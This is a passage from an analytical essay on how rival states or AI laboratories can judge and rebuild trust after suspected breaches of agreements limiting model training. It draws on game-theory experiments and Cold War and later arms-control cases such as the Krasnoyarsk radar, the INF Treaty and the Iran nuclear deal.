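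Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make two replies. The first is that leaders partly infer an opponent's interests from its past conduct. A state that backs down shows that it cares little about the issue or has a lot to lose by fighting, and leaders may remember that conclusion long after they stop mentioning the incident behind it. Press accepted that such inferences would count as reputation, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say he paid them much less attention in his case studies.

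Their second reply is that he looked at the wrong moment, because by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already absorbed the record and are discussing new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Costa Mendez, concluded from British behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956 and over Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. A historian who read only the discussions after the invasion would have found no direct sign of this reasoning. Costa Mendez was badly wrong, so although the case is evidence that leaders use the record, it doesn't show that they use it well.

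In a statistical study, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's past actions were strongly related to its chance of facing a new dispute. The relationship persisted after changes of leader and extended to countries that had only watched the earlier dispute, but it seemed weaker when the issues differed. A sceptic replying to them in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since Downs and Jones would also expect a record to matter most where the stakes and pressures are similar.

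The dispute is mainly about resolve, and *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2020 review, criticises the wider literature for neglecting other kinds of reputation. A state can be resolute and still break treaties. Evidence on alliances is closer to A's problem. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than those that break them.

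Past conduct may also be a better guide to whether a party will comply with a treaty than to whether it will carry out a threat, because treaties are public and written, whereas threats are often vague. That advantage disappears when the promise is vague, as the laboratories' endorsement of slower development was.

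## Choosing a response and rebuilding trust

A estimates how likely B is to keep each promise, then must decide how to respond. In the running example, A's trust that B will comply next quarter is 0.66 after an observed breach. Whether that is enough depends on the threshold set out earlier, which is higher the more A would lose by being the only side to hold back.

| Loss from holding back alone, relative to the gain from mutual restraint | Threshold | Before the breach (trust 0.81) | After the breach (trust 0.66) |
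|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Three times as large | 0.75 | Hold back | Stop relying on B |
| Nine times as large | 0.90 | Don't rely on B without inspection | Don't rely on B without inspection |

Two governments can therefore agree completely about B and still respond differently, because one of them has more to lose.

### Four responses to a suspected breach

**Inquiry.** Asking B what happened is easy and may reveal a false alarm. But an inquiry is worth the delay only if one of its possible results would change A's decision. Suppose A's threshold for relying on B is 0.75, and its imperfect checks indicate a breach, which lowers its trust to 0.68. If A repeats the same kind of check and finds nothing, its trust rises only to 0.70, so it would stop relying on B anyway. An inquiry that establishes what B did would leave trust at 0.85 if B had complied and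 0.66 if it had not, so it could change the decision. A should also set a deadline, because a long inquiry benefits B if B did breach the agreement.

**Closer inspection** suits a rival that A distrusts but still wants an agreement with. Under the perfect inspection described earlier, an opportunist complies 94% of the time, so A could expect B to comply with probability 0.94 even if the chance that B is reliable is only 0.16. But B may have secrets to protect, and A will learn little about B's type while the inspectors are there.

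**Proportionate suspension.** A suspends some of its own obligations, roughly in proportion to what B gained from the breach. If B trained a model 20% larger than the limit, A might exceed the limit by the same 20% until B deletes the model, while still reporting accidents. This removes much of the benefit of cheating and leaves the other promises in force. However, B may see the suspension as a new breach unless the agreement already allows it.

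**Withdrawal.** A should leave if B refuses every form of inspection that would bring A's trust above its threshold. Leaving is also the fastest way for A to protect itself when waiting is too dangerous. But withdrawal is the hardest response to reverse, and if B was innocent, it ends an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### Forgiving and unforgiving rules

Because A and B will deal with each other for years, A also needs a general rule for responding to breaches. Game theorists often compare tit-for-tat with a harsher rule, permanent punishment (usually called Grim), and a gentler one, tit-for-two-tats. Under Grim, A cooperates until B's first breach and never again. Under tit-for-two-tats, A punishes B only after two breaches in a row.

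All three work well if both sides see every move correctly. Suppose, however, that A and B both follow tit-for-tat and A's checks raise a single false alarm:

| Quarter | A | B | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | A's checks wrongly report that B trained |
| 2 | Trains | Holds back | B sees A train |
| 3 | Holds back | Trains | A sees B train |
| 4 | Trains | Holds back | B sees A train |

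Each side is now punishing the other for its last punishment, and this continues until another error interrupts it. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, each side earns 4 and 0 in alternate quarters, an average of 2 instead of the 3 it could have earned every quarter.

Permanent punishment does worse because, with the error rates of the running example, even a reliable laboratory faces a reported breach in 4.4% of quarters. If two reliable laboratories both punish permanently, their agreement has a 51% chance of collapsing within two years.

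Tit-for-two-tats would ignore nearly all of these reports, but an opportunist can exploit it by cheating every other quarter. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would then average 3.5 points and A 1.5. A can reduce this risk by keeping a running total of reports, so that repeated breaches count even if no two are consecutive.

A can deter cheating without retaliating after every alarm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game in which one side is tempted to attack and the other sees a noisy signal before it responds. If B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and A's checks catch every breach but raise false alarms 2% of the time, B gains nothing by cheating as long as A retaliates after at least 34% of alarms. If the checks catch only half of all breaches, the threshold rises to 69%. A can therefore be more forgiving when its checks are better.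 These figures assume that A can retaliate quickly enough to cancel B's advantage.

### An experiment with noisy moves

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people deal with such errors. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the same pair had a seven in eight chance of playing again, so a game lasted about eight rounds. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each player's move one time in eight. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

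A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. At the higher benefits, they cooperated in 49–61% of rounds.

The possibility of errors made people more patient. With a benefit of 8 points and no errors, subjects kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time. That figure was 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many subjects said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

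Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which rules the subjects had used and simulated how many points each rule would earn against that mix of opponents.

| Rule | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Punish permanently after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Punish permanently after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
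| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

When the benefit of cooperation was 8 points, permanent punishment after one defection scored 19% less than tit-for-two-tats, while tit-for-tat scored only 2% less. Permanent punishment scored nearly as well as the forgiving rules if it began only after three bad rounds. But when the benefit was 3 points, constant defection scored highest, so A should judge how much mutual restraint is worth before deciding to be lenient.

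Some rules that exploited patient partners would have earned slightly more. The subjects didn't use them, but a laboratory with a staff of strategists might well find them. The subjects also played for small sums and couldn't talk to each other. Within these limits, the main finding seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

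### Spirals, traps and cycles

Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why a single mistake can do lasting damage even between parties that both want peace. In their main model, each party is either normal, with stag hunt payoffs, or bad and always hostile. The parties take turns moving first, and each occasionally misreads a peaceful move as hostile. The outcome depends on whether the other side knows about the mistake.

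Two normal parties, A and B, always reach lasting peace eventually if both see every signal. If A retaliates after a false alarm, B can see what prompted the retaliation and doesn't take it as proof that A is hostile.

If only A sees the alarm, B sees A's reaction as an unprovoked hostile act and responds in kind, which confirms A's fears. This is a conflict spiral, a long conflict that starts from one misreading. When mistakes are rare, each is so alarming that a single one in the first round can make the spiral permanent, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a conflict trap. Normal and bad parties then behave identically, so neither side can learn from the other's conduct that it misjudged the other.

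In a third version, the parties remember only the last move and know how long ago they last made a fresh start. As time passes, it becomes more likely that a mistake started the conflict, so the conflict becomes weaker evidence that the rival is bad. Eventually one side tries cooperating again, which creates a cycle of conflict and peace. Suppose each side gives the other a 0.6 chance of being normal, the stag hunt payoffs apply, and 2% of peaceful moves look hostile. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas, the parties try again every 21 rounds. If better monitoring halves the error rate, they try again only every 42 rounds, because each sign of hostility is now more convincing. Better monitoring on its own therefore makes conflicts rarer but longer, and two normal parties still spend about 19% of their time in conflict.

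The players in this model care only about the current round and can't ask each other what happened. Governments can ask, so the model probably exaggerates how easily they would fall into a trap. The model also gives A a strong reason to tell B what its checks reported before retaliating, even if that reveals something about its sources. An inquiry may clear B, and if it doesn't, B will at least know why A responded as it did.

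The running example shows the harm from a trap. Suppose A and B are considering a promise so tempting that an opportunist would certainly break it, while a reliable rival would keep it 95% of the time. A's trust in this promise is 0.95 times the probability that B is reliable, and A's threshold for relying on B is 0.5. After an observed breach, trust is 0.15, so A should not rely on B. But if an easier promise stays in force and A sees B keep it for four quarters, the probability that B is reliable rises to 0.54. A's trust in the harder promise is then 0.51, and A can cooperate again.

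When imperfect checks indicate a breach, A loses less trust than it would after observing one, but it needs seven clean reports for its trust to pass the same threshold.

If A suspends the whole agreement, neither recovery can begin. B is then free to train, which both a reliable rival and an opportunist would do, so its conduct gives A no evidence about its type. If B's leadership has a one in ten chance of changing each quarter, A's estimate will return towards 0.6, but it will take more than four years to pass 0.5.

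Some of the Harvard subjects seem to have fallen into a similar trap. At the highest benefit, 16% of them defected in more than 85% of rounds, even though constant defection earned far less than cooperative rules. They cooperated so rarely that they had little chance to discover this. After a breach, A should therefore keep in force at least one promise that it can check and whose violation it could survive.

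### What helps to repair trust

A new agreement with modest stakes lets B rebuild its record without exposing A to a large loss. But in Kydd's reassurance game, the stakes must fall within the range where benign and non-benign types act differently. If each side thinks there is a 0.16 chance that the other is benign, the first agreement's stakes must be between 0.32 and 0.47 times those of the final one.

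**Promises and apologies.** *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied what a partner can say after behaving badly. Each of the 262 participants received $6 a round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The participants thought they were playing with another person, but the researchers had scripted the partner's moves. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the remaining five.

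Before the first two rounds, half of the participants received false messages saying that their partner would return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or neither. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the share of participants who passed the money. The last column is a projection from the researchers' model.

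| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, without earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology, without earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, with no later promise or apology | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

The promise restored trust sooner, but good conduct alone eventually restored it just as well. None of the apology's effects was statistically significant. Earlier lies did lasting harm to trust and reduced the promise's effect in the third round by 51 points, to almost nothing.

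Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. Their experiment included only five rounds of good behaviour, too few to support "never", but it makes sense that deception does more lasting damage, because a lie shows that the bad conduct was deliberate. In the running example, suppose an opportunist is 100 times as likely as a reliable rival to hide a breach behind false records. A would then need to see ten quarters of compliance before it could rely on B for the tempting promise, compared with four after an ordinary observed breach.

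The experiment also made trust easier to rebuild than it would be after a suspended agreement, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even when they had kept their money. If A stops relying on B and nothing replaces the old promise, A never learns what B would have done.

**Admission and compensation.** The apology in the experiment contained no explanation or offer to make up the loss. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan (1999) in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation. B should therefore say exactly what it did and make up A's loss. Besides deleting a forbidden model, B could let A use as much extra computing as B used. A should also admit its own mistakes. If A retaliated after a false alarm, telling B so could stop B from treating the retaliation as evidence of hostility.

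B can offer A more access than the old agreement required, for instance by letting inspectors visit at short notice for a year. This protects A immediately, even if A's opinion of B hasn't changed.

**Domestic choices.** A rival that distrusts A may be afraid to cut back its training first, because A could take advantage. It can still build trust by changing how it runs its own affairs. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and eased emigration for persecuted Soviet Jews, which increased Western trust in Soviet intentions without weakening Soviet defences. A laboratory could give its safety team the power to stop a training run, or a government could protect employees who report violations. An opportunist gives up more by making such changes than a reliable rival does, because they make later cheating harder, but A has to check that the new powers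 and protections are real.

Conspicuous acts are also harder to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long associated with apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup. White South Africans could hardly mistake the gesture for hostility.

### When a single breach could be decisive

All of this assumes that there will be later rounds. A critic can object that with AI there may be none, because a rival that secretly trains a sufficiently powerful model could gain a permanent advantage or cause a catastrophe. Patience works in an eight-round game with small payments because a player who trusts the wrong partner loses little and can try again.

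The objection holds if one hidden breach is enough to do irreversible harm, A cannot discover it in time, and A is safer if it trains too. If the loss from B's breach is 99 times the gain from mutual restraint, the trust threshold is 0.99. Even if A were certain that B was reliable, its trust in B would be only 0.95, so no record of good conduct could justify relying on B without inspection.

The third condition fails if B's model would endanger A equally whether or not A had its own. A should then focus on detecting and preventing the breach, since starting its own run would only add a second danger.

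A defender of forgiveness can reply that the parties should divide a large commitment into stages, so that no single breach is decisive. This works only if a short breach does disproportionately less harm than a long one. Suppose A gains 1 point from a year of mutual restraint and would lose 9 points if B got a 12-month head start, which gives a threshold of 0.90. If A would lose only 0.25 points from a three-month head start, the same amount it gains from three months of restraint, the threshold for a quarterly commitment is 0.50. But if the loss fell only in proportion to the length of the head start, to 2.25 points, the threshold would still be 0.90.

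Stages also give inspectors more chances to catch a long breach. Suppose B needs a year of secret training to gain a decisive lead, and A inspects after three, six and nine months. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of detecting the training run, A has an 87.5% chance of discovering it before it ends. If B needs only three months, the first inspection comes too late. Staged commitments therefore protect A only while a decisive model takes much longer to train than A takes to inspect and respond. A more efficient training method could remove that margin during an agreement.

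## How governments judged each other in arms control

From 1983 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about a radar station in Siberia. They disagreed about what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, what the radar was for and whether it cast doubt on other Soviet promises. Two AI rivals might argue about a training run in much the same way. Both governments later released some of their files, so historians can compare what officials said in public with what they told each other. Much of the record on later disputes, such as those over Russian missiles and Iran's nuclear programme, is still secret.

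### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred each side from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles, so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. Such a defence would need large radars that take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. But it allowed the same kind of radar anywhere for tracking objects in space or monitoring arms control agreements. Whether a radar was legal could therefore depend on its purpose, which satellite photographs could not show directly.

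American spy satellites found the radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, when construction was well under way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*. It stood hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites. In a report to Congress, Reagan (1984) concluded that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and within two years his administration was calling it a violation without qualification.

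Officials disagreed much more about what the radar was for. Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, described three explanations that British and American officials were considering:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking satellites | The site might suit the orbits of planned Soviet satellites | The radar also covered the one gap in Soviet early warning |
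| Early warning, built inland for convenience | Two earlier stations on the tundra had proved impossible to maintain, and this site was near a railway | An inland site lost about 6 of the 22 minutes of warning before a submarine's missile arrived |
| "Battle management", or guiding interceptors to incoming warheads | Senior officials thought the antennas were at the right angle | There were no interceptors nearby and no protection against a nuclear blast |

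A British assessment called battle management "unlikely" and the Soviet explanation "plausible". Even the sceptics thought early warning was the most likely explanation, which would still break the treaty. Most senior American officials preferred the explanation that the Soviet Union was preparing to "break out" of the treaty with a national defence. When sceptics pointed to the missing protection, the officials replied that builders could add it later.

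That reply weakens the sceptics' evidence but doesn't cancel it. Suppose an analyst thought the radar was equally likely to have been built for convenience or for battle management. If 90% of radars built for convenience would lack protection at that stage, and 50% of battle-management radars would, the lack of protection should lower the chance of battle management from 50% to 36%.

The same official could also sound more or less alarmed depending on the question. Gordon's *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is ‘Potentially Quite Vulnerable’* (1986) reported that Robert Gates, a senior official at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told a senator that such radars were "potentially quite vulnerable" and that analysts disagreed about their value for missile defence. But in a speech covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Held Outspending U.S. on Strategic Defense*, Gates argued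 that all Soviet work on missile defence, taken together, suggested that Moscow might be preparing to defend the whole country. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only one would be misled about the CIA's view.

Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 with staff and scientists. They found shoddy construction and no blast protection, and announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The State Department did not change its position. The visitors had good evidence about whether the radar was meant for battle management, but the treaty also banned an early-warning radar at that location, however badly built.

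Soviet officials already knew this. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, conceded in a December 1986 note that the radar contradicted the treaty. He wrote that it faced inwards to cover a missile threat from the north-east, and he recorded the "numerous explanations" about space that Moscow had given the Americans. The note was released by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

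Two Soviet experts who had worked on arms control, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that cost had determined the choice of site, an account Michael Krepon retells in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had severe weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose an inland site and a cover story. Insiders have some reason to say the motive was thrift rather than aggression, but their account matches what American analysts had suspected in 1985 and the cheap construction that the visitors saw.

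Senior American officials were therefore right about the breach but probably wrong about the reason for it. In Tomz's terms, the Soviet government had behaved more like a fair-weather borrower than a lemon, because it broke a rule that had become expensive to keep. It then lied about the breach for six years, and the shortage of railways does not excuse that.

### What Washington did about the radar

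In a 1984 report, Reagan warned that known violations made people suspect undetected ones. The report listed seven disputes with the Soviet Union, and a later order, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (published by the Office of the Historian), described a "continuing pattern". Boris Yeltsin confirmed part of this pattern in 1992 when he admitted that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological weapons programme, as the report had charged. But the report described its evidence on nuclear tests and two missiles as ambiguous, and an observer who treated every probable breach as proven would have lowered their trust in the Soviet Union too far.

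Public accusations also did not reliably show what governments privately believed, because they served political purposes. Time's *A report on arms infractions* noted that Reagan held back an advisory committee's hawkish report for ten months while he took a softer line towards Moscow during his election campaign. He said he had not had time to study it.

By July 1988, Reagan had to decide whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend its own obligations under the treaty. Colin Powell, his national security adviser, told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that "your advisors are split". Most of them thought the radar met the legal definition. Some wanted to say so, because a government that held back in such a clear case would be unlikely to act in a less clear one. Others pointed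 out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. A declaration without a response might look weak and might also lead Congress to pass laws binding the administration to the treaty.

Officials who agreed about the evidence still disagreed about how to respond. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the administration eventually declared a violation but not a material breach. It also said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

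Reagan had not applied that rule a few months earlier. In December 1987, he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles within days of accusing the Soviet Union of another ABM violation (Los Angeles Times, 1987). If the radar had destroyed American trust in every Soviet promise, he should have refused to sign. One explanation is that the missile treaty provided for inspections and so required less trust. Another is that the later refusal was meant to pressure the Soviet Union into complying, since it blocked the treaty Mikhail Gorbachev most wanted, which covered long-range weapons.

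The Soviet government proposed several compromises, including turning the site into a space centre, before agreeing in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty. He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Katayev's note, written almost three years earlier, makes Shevardnadze's account hard to accept in full, though the note doesn't show who read it.

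A senior American official said that such candour increased confidence in the Soviet Union. But Shevardnadze also told parliament that removing the radar would open the way to the treaty on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union had both a new leadership and a strong incentive to reach a treaty, so we can't tell from this episode whether the admission came from greater honesty or from the need for a treaty. Demolition began only in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

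### Gorbachev's concessions and the INF inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Soviet negotiators made most of the concessions. The National Security Archive (2019) published records showing that in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on these missiles conditional on agreements about long-range weapons and missile defence. In April, he agreed to include shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union eventually gave up 239 new Oka missiles, although by its own account they could fly only 400 kilometres, and many Soviet officers resented the loss.

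Gorbachev also accepted more intrusive inspection than the Americans were ready for. The United States had demanded strict verification for years, but once the Soviets agreed, some U.S. officials worried about Soviet espionage, and European governments questioned inspections on their territory. Washington cut back its own plan, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported. The Soviet offer was good evidence of willingness to comply, but the episode also showed that American reluctance to admit inspectors did not mean the United States planned to cheat.

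In a memorandum, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for the February concession mainly on tactical grounds. A scandal had weakened Reagan, time was running out for an agreement, and a bold initiative would distract Europeans from the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing. He added that the concession would not harm Soviet security. An American who had read the memorandum in 1987 might have trusted the Soviet Union less. But a calculated concession can still be evidence of a government's intentions if a government planning to cheat would have been less likely to make it. Such a government might have separated the negotiations, but it would have been much less willing to invite inspectors into its missile plants.

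The inspections were extensive from the start. In the first 60 days, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so inspectors had to check that no SS-20 left inside one, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its launchers in May 1991.

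Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on inspection became a symbol of growing trust. Kydd found a similar change when he applied his reassurance model to the views of American politicians, analysts and newspapers. Walsh (2007) recounts in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* that Gorbachev's 1985 proposals, which required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union, hardly affected American opinion. But the INF concessions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the acceptance of revolutions in eastern Europe persuaded both liberals and conservatives.

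Opinion inside the government changed less evenly. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The incoming administration of George H. W. Bush disagreed about how to respond, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate*. Bush told Gorbachev that he needed time to review the issues, and the National Security Archive argues that this delay wasted at least a year of possible arms reductions. The documents can't prove this, because it depends on what would have happened without the delay.

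Each faction could find support in the same intelligence. Officials who believed in Gorbachev took the analysts' report on the Soviet withdrawals as confirmation of their view. Others stressed its warning that the Soviet army was becoming smaller but more modern and effective, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

### Whether trust or power changed

American policy may have softened more because the Soviet Union was growing weaker than because American officials trusted it more. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* argued at the time that the Soviet troop cuts almost certainly resulted from a worsening crisis of Soviet communism, whatever Gorbachev intended. By April 1990, American intelligence judged that the cuts had seriously reduced Soviet military strength. An official who still distrusted Gorbachev could have supported better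 relations on that evidence alone.

American military pressure is a weaker explanation. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig examined Soviet documents on Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space and concluded that the plan was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control.

The troop cuts changed both power and trust. Giving up half a million soldiers is a credible signal because it makes a state weaker, so nobody can tell from the American response alone which change mattered more. Inspection is a slightly better test because letting a rival watch a factory gate doesn't weaken an army. Matlock's view that inspection increased trust is therefore harder to explain by a shift in power.

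Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, proposes that policymakers believe a reassuring signal when the leader who sends it risks his own political position, for example by defying his generals. He studied nine Soviet signals from the Cold War and judged that American policymakers assessed five of them correctly, including the 1988 troop cuts, but misjudged others, including a troop reduction in 1956. The Oka concession fits his theory because it angered the Soviet military. It also fits Kydd's broader theory, because giving up a new missile was a significant military sacrifice, so this case doesn't show which theory is right.

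Even officials who trusted Gorbachev didn't always reward him, so a Soviet official who judged American trust by American aid would have badly underestimated it. Walsh compares two American responses to the same Soviet conduct. The Bush administration and the Democrats in Congress broadly agreed on reforming NATO to reassure Moscow, and this happened quickly, but they disagreed about how much aid to give. A Senate committee approved $1.2 billion over three years for Poland and Hungary, while the administration, worried about the budget deficit, had offered much less, including a $100 million business fund for Poland. Bush and his national security adviser later called the Polish programme "embarrassingly meager".

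### The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections ended in 2001, although American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under a separate treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times. In 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729 and said Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to shorter distances from a mobile launcher. The treaty allowed the longer flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. If the officials were right, each test could look legal on its own, and analysts could detect the breach only by connecting the two.

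Russia replied that the missile's range was just under the limit. In January 2019, it displayed the missile's launch container to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away and argued that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Outsiders could not check either side's best evidence, because the United States kept its data on the flight tests secret.

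Nobody outside the Russian government knows for certain why it built the missile. Krepon's admittedly speculative explanation is that the General Staff had never forgiven Gorbachev's concessions and that Vladimir Putin agreed. Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while its neighbours built such missiles. The end of the INF inspections may also have made cheating easier, as it would for an opportunist in the running example. But Russia's leaders, its neighbours' arsenals and its relations with the United States had all changed since 1987, so the timing doesn't establish any one cause.

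The Obama and Trump administrations both believed that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but Obama stayed in it and Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave. Trump also complained that the treaty did not limit China. The treaty ended in August 2019. The two administrations' shared belief that Russia had cheated can't by itself explain why only one of them withdrew. A new president and the growth of Chinese forces probably made the difference.

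### South Africa and Iraq

A state that has disarmed may find it hard to convince others that it has. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed secret weapons without inspectors present. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account within a few years, but the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed.

| | South Africa | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to disarm | The government's own | The UN Security Council ordered it in 1991, after Iraq lost a war |
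| Secret destruction | Six nuclear weapons, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 | Many chemical and biological weapons and missiles, in 1991 |
| Disclosure | The president revealed the programme in 1993 | Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995 |
| Records | Inspectors could compare detailed plant records with the remaining uranium | Records of the destruction were incomplete |
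| Access | Inspectors could visit almost any site they asked to see | Officials often obstructed inspectors in the 1990s but gave much better access in 2002–03 |

South Africa wasn't fully candid either. For about 20 months after joining the treaty, it let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check its uranium without telling them it had built six bombs. Its later disclosure was convincing because the inspectors could test it. A hidden seventh bomb would probably have left a gap in the uranium accounts, and the inspectors found no sign that anything was missing.

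Iraq's missing records were much weaker evidence of banned weapons than many governments thought, because a state might fail to produce records whether it had hastily destroyed its weapons or kept some. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. In March 2003, after more than three months of new inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived that programme. The invasion began that month, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

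Some of the distrust was reasonable because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so the fixed image of an enemy described earlier does not fully explain it. Suppose an analyst began with a 90% belief that Iraq had hidden weapons and thought that inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. A clean report should then have lowered the estimate only to 82%. If the inspectors had a 90% chance of finding them, the estimate should have fallen to 47%. The analyst would be wrong to leave the estimate at 90%, or to treat the inspectors' failure to find anything as further proof of concealment.

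The invasion also doesn't prove that American leaders had become more certain about Iraq. After the attacks of September 2001, they may have been less willing to accept the same risk. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, so some officials wanted it for other reasons. Saddam told American interrogators after his capture that he had feared looking weak to Iran, so he had reason to make a disarmed Iraq behave somewhat like an armed one.

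South Africa's success has other possible explanations. Its government was ending apartheid and wanted to end the country's international isolation, and no major power was trying to overthrow it. The comparison supports the value of records and access, but the two countries differ in so many ways that a government can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

### The 2015 Iran agreement

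In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment of uranium, shrink its stockpile and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016, Iran twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, and both times it corrected this by sending heavy water abroad.

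The Trump administration accepted that record at first, certifying Iran's compliance to Congress in April and July 2017. In October, Trump declined to certify the agreement, even though his defence secretary, James Mattis, had told senators that month that staying in it was in the national interest. Trump withdrew in May 2018.

Trump objected mainly to the terms of the Iran nuclear agreement. Some of its limits would expire, and it did not cover Iran's missiles or support for armed groups. A week before he withdrew, Israel revealed records of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, which he cited as proof that Iran had lied. The records were evidence about what kind of state Iran was, and they justified some doubt about what it might do when the limits expired. They were much weaker evidence that Iran was exceeding the limits in 2018, when inspectors were measuring its stockpile.

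A change of leader explains a government's actions most clearly in this case, out of the five. The inspectors' findings hardly changed between January 2017 and May 2018, but the presidency had passed to Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement. Britain, France and Germany had the same reports and stayed in the agreement. If Trump's opponent had won in 2016, the United States would probably have stayed too.

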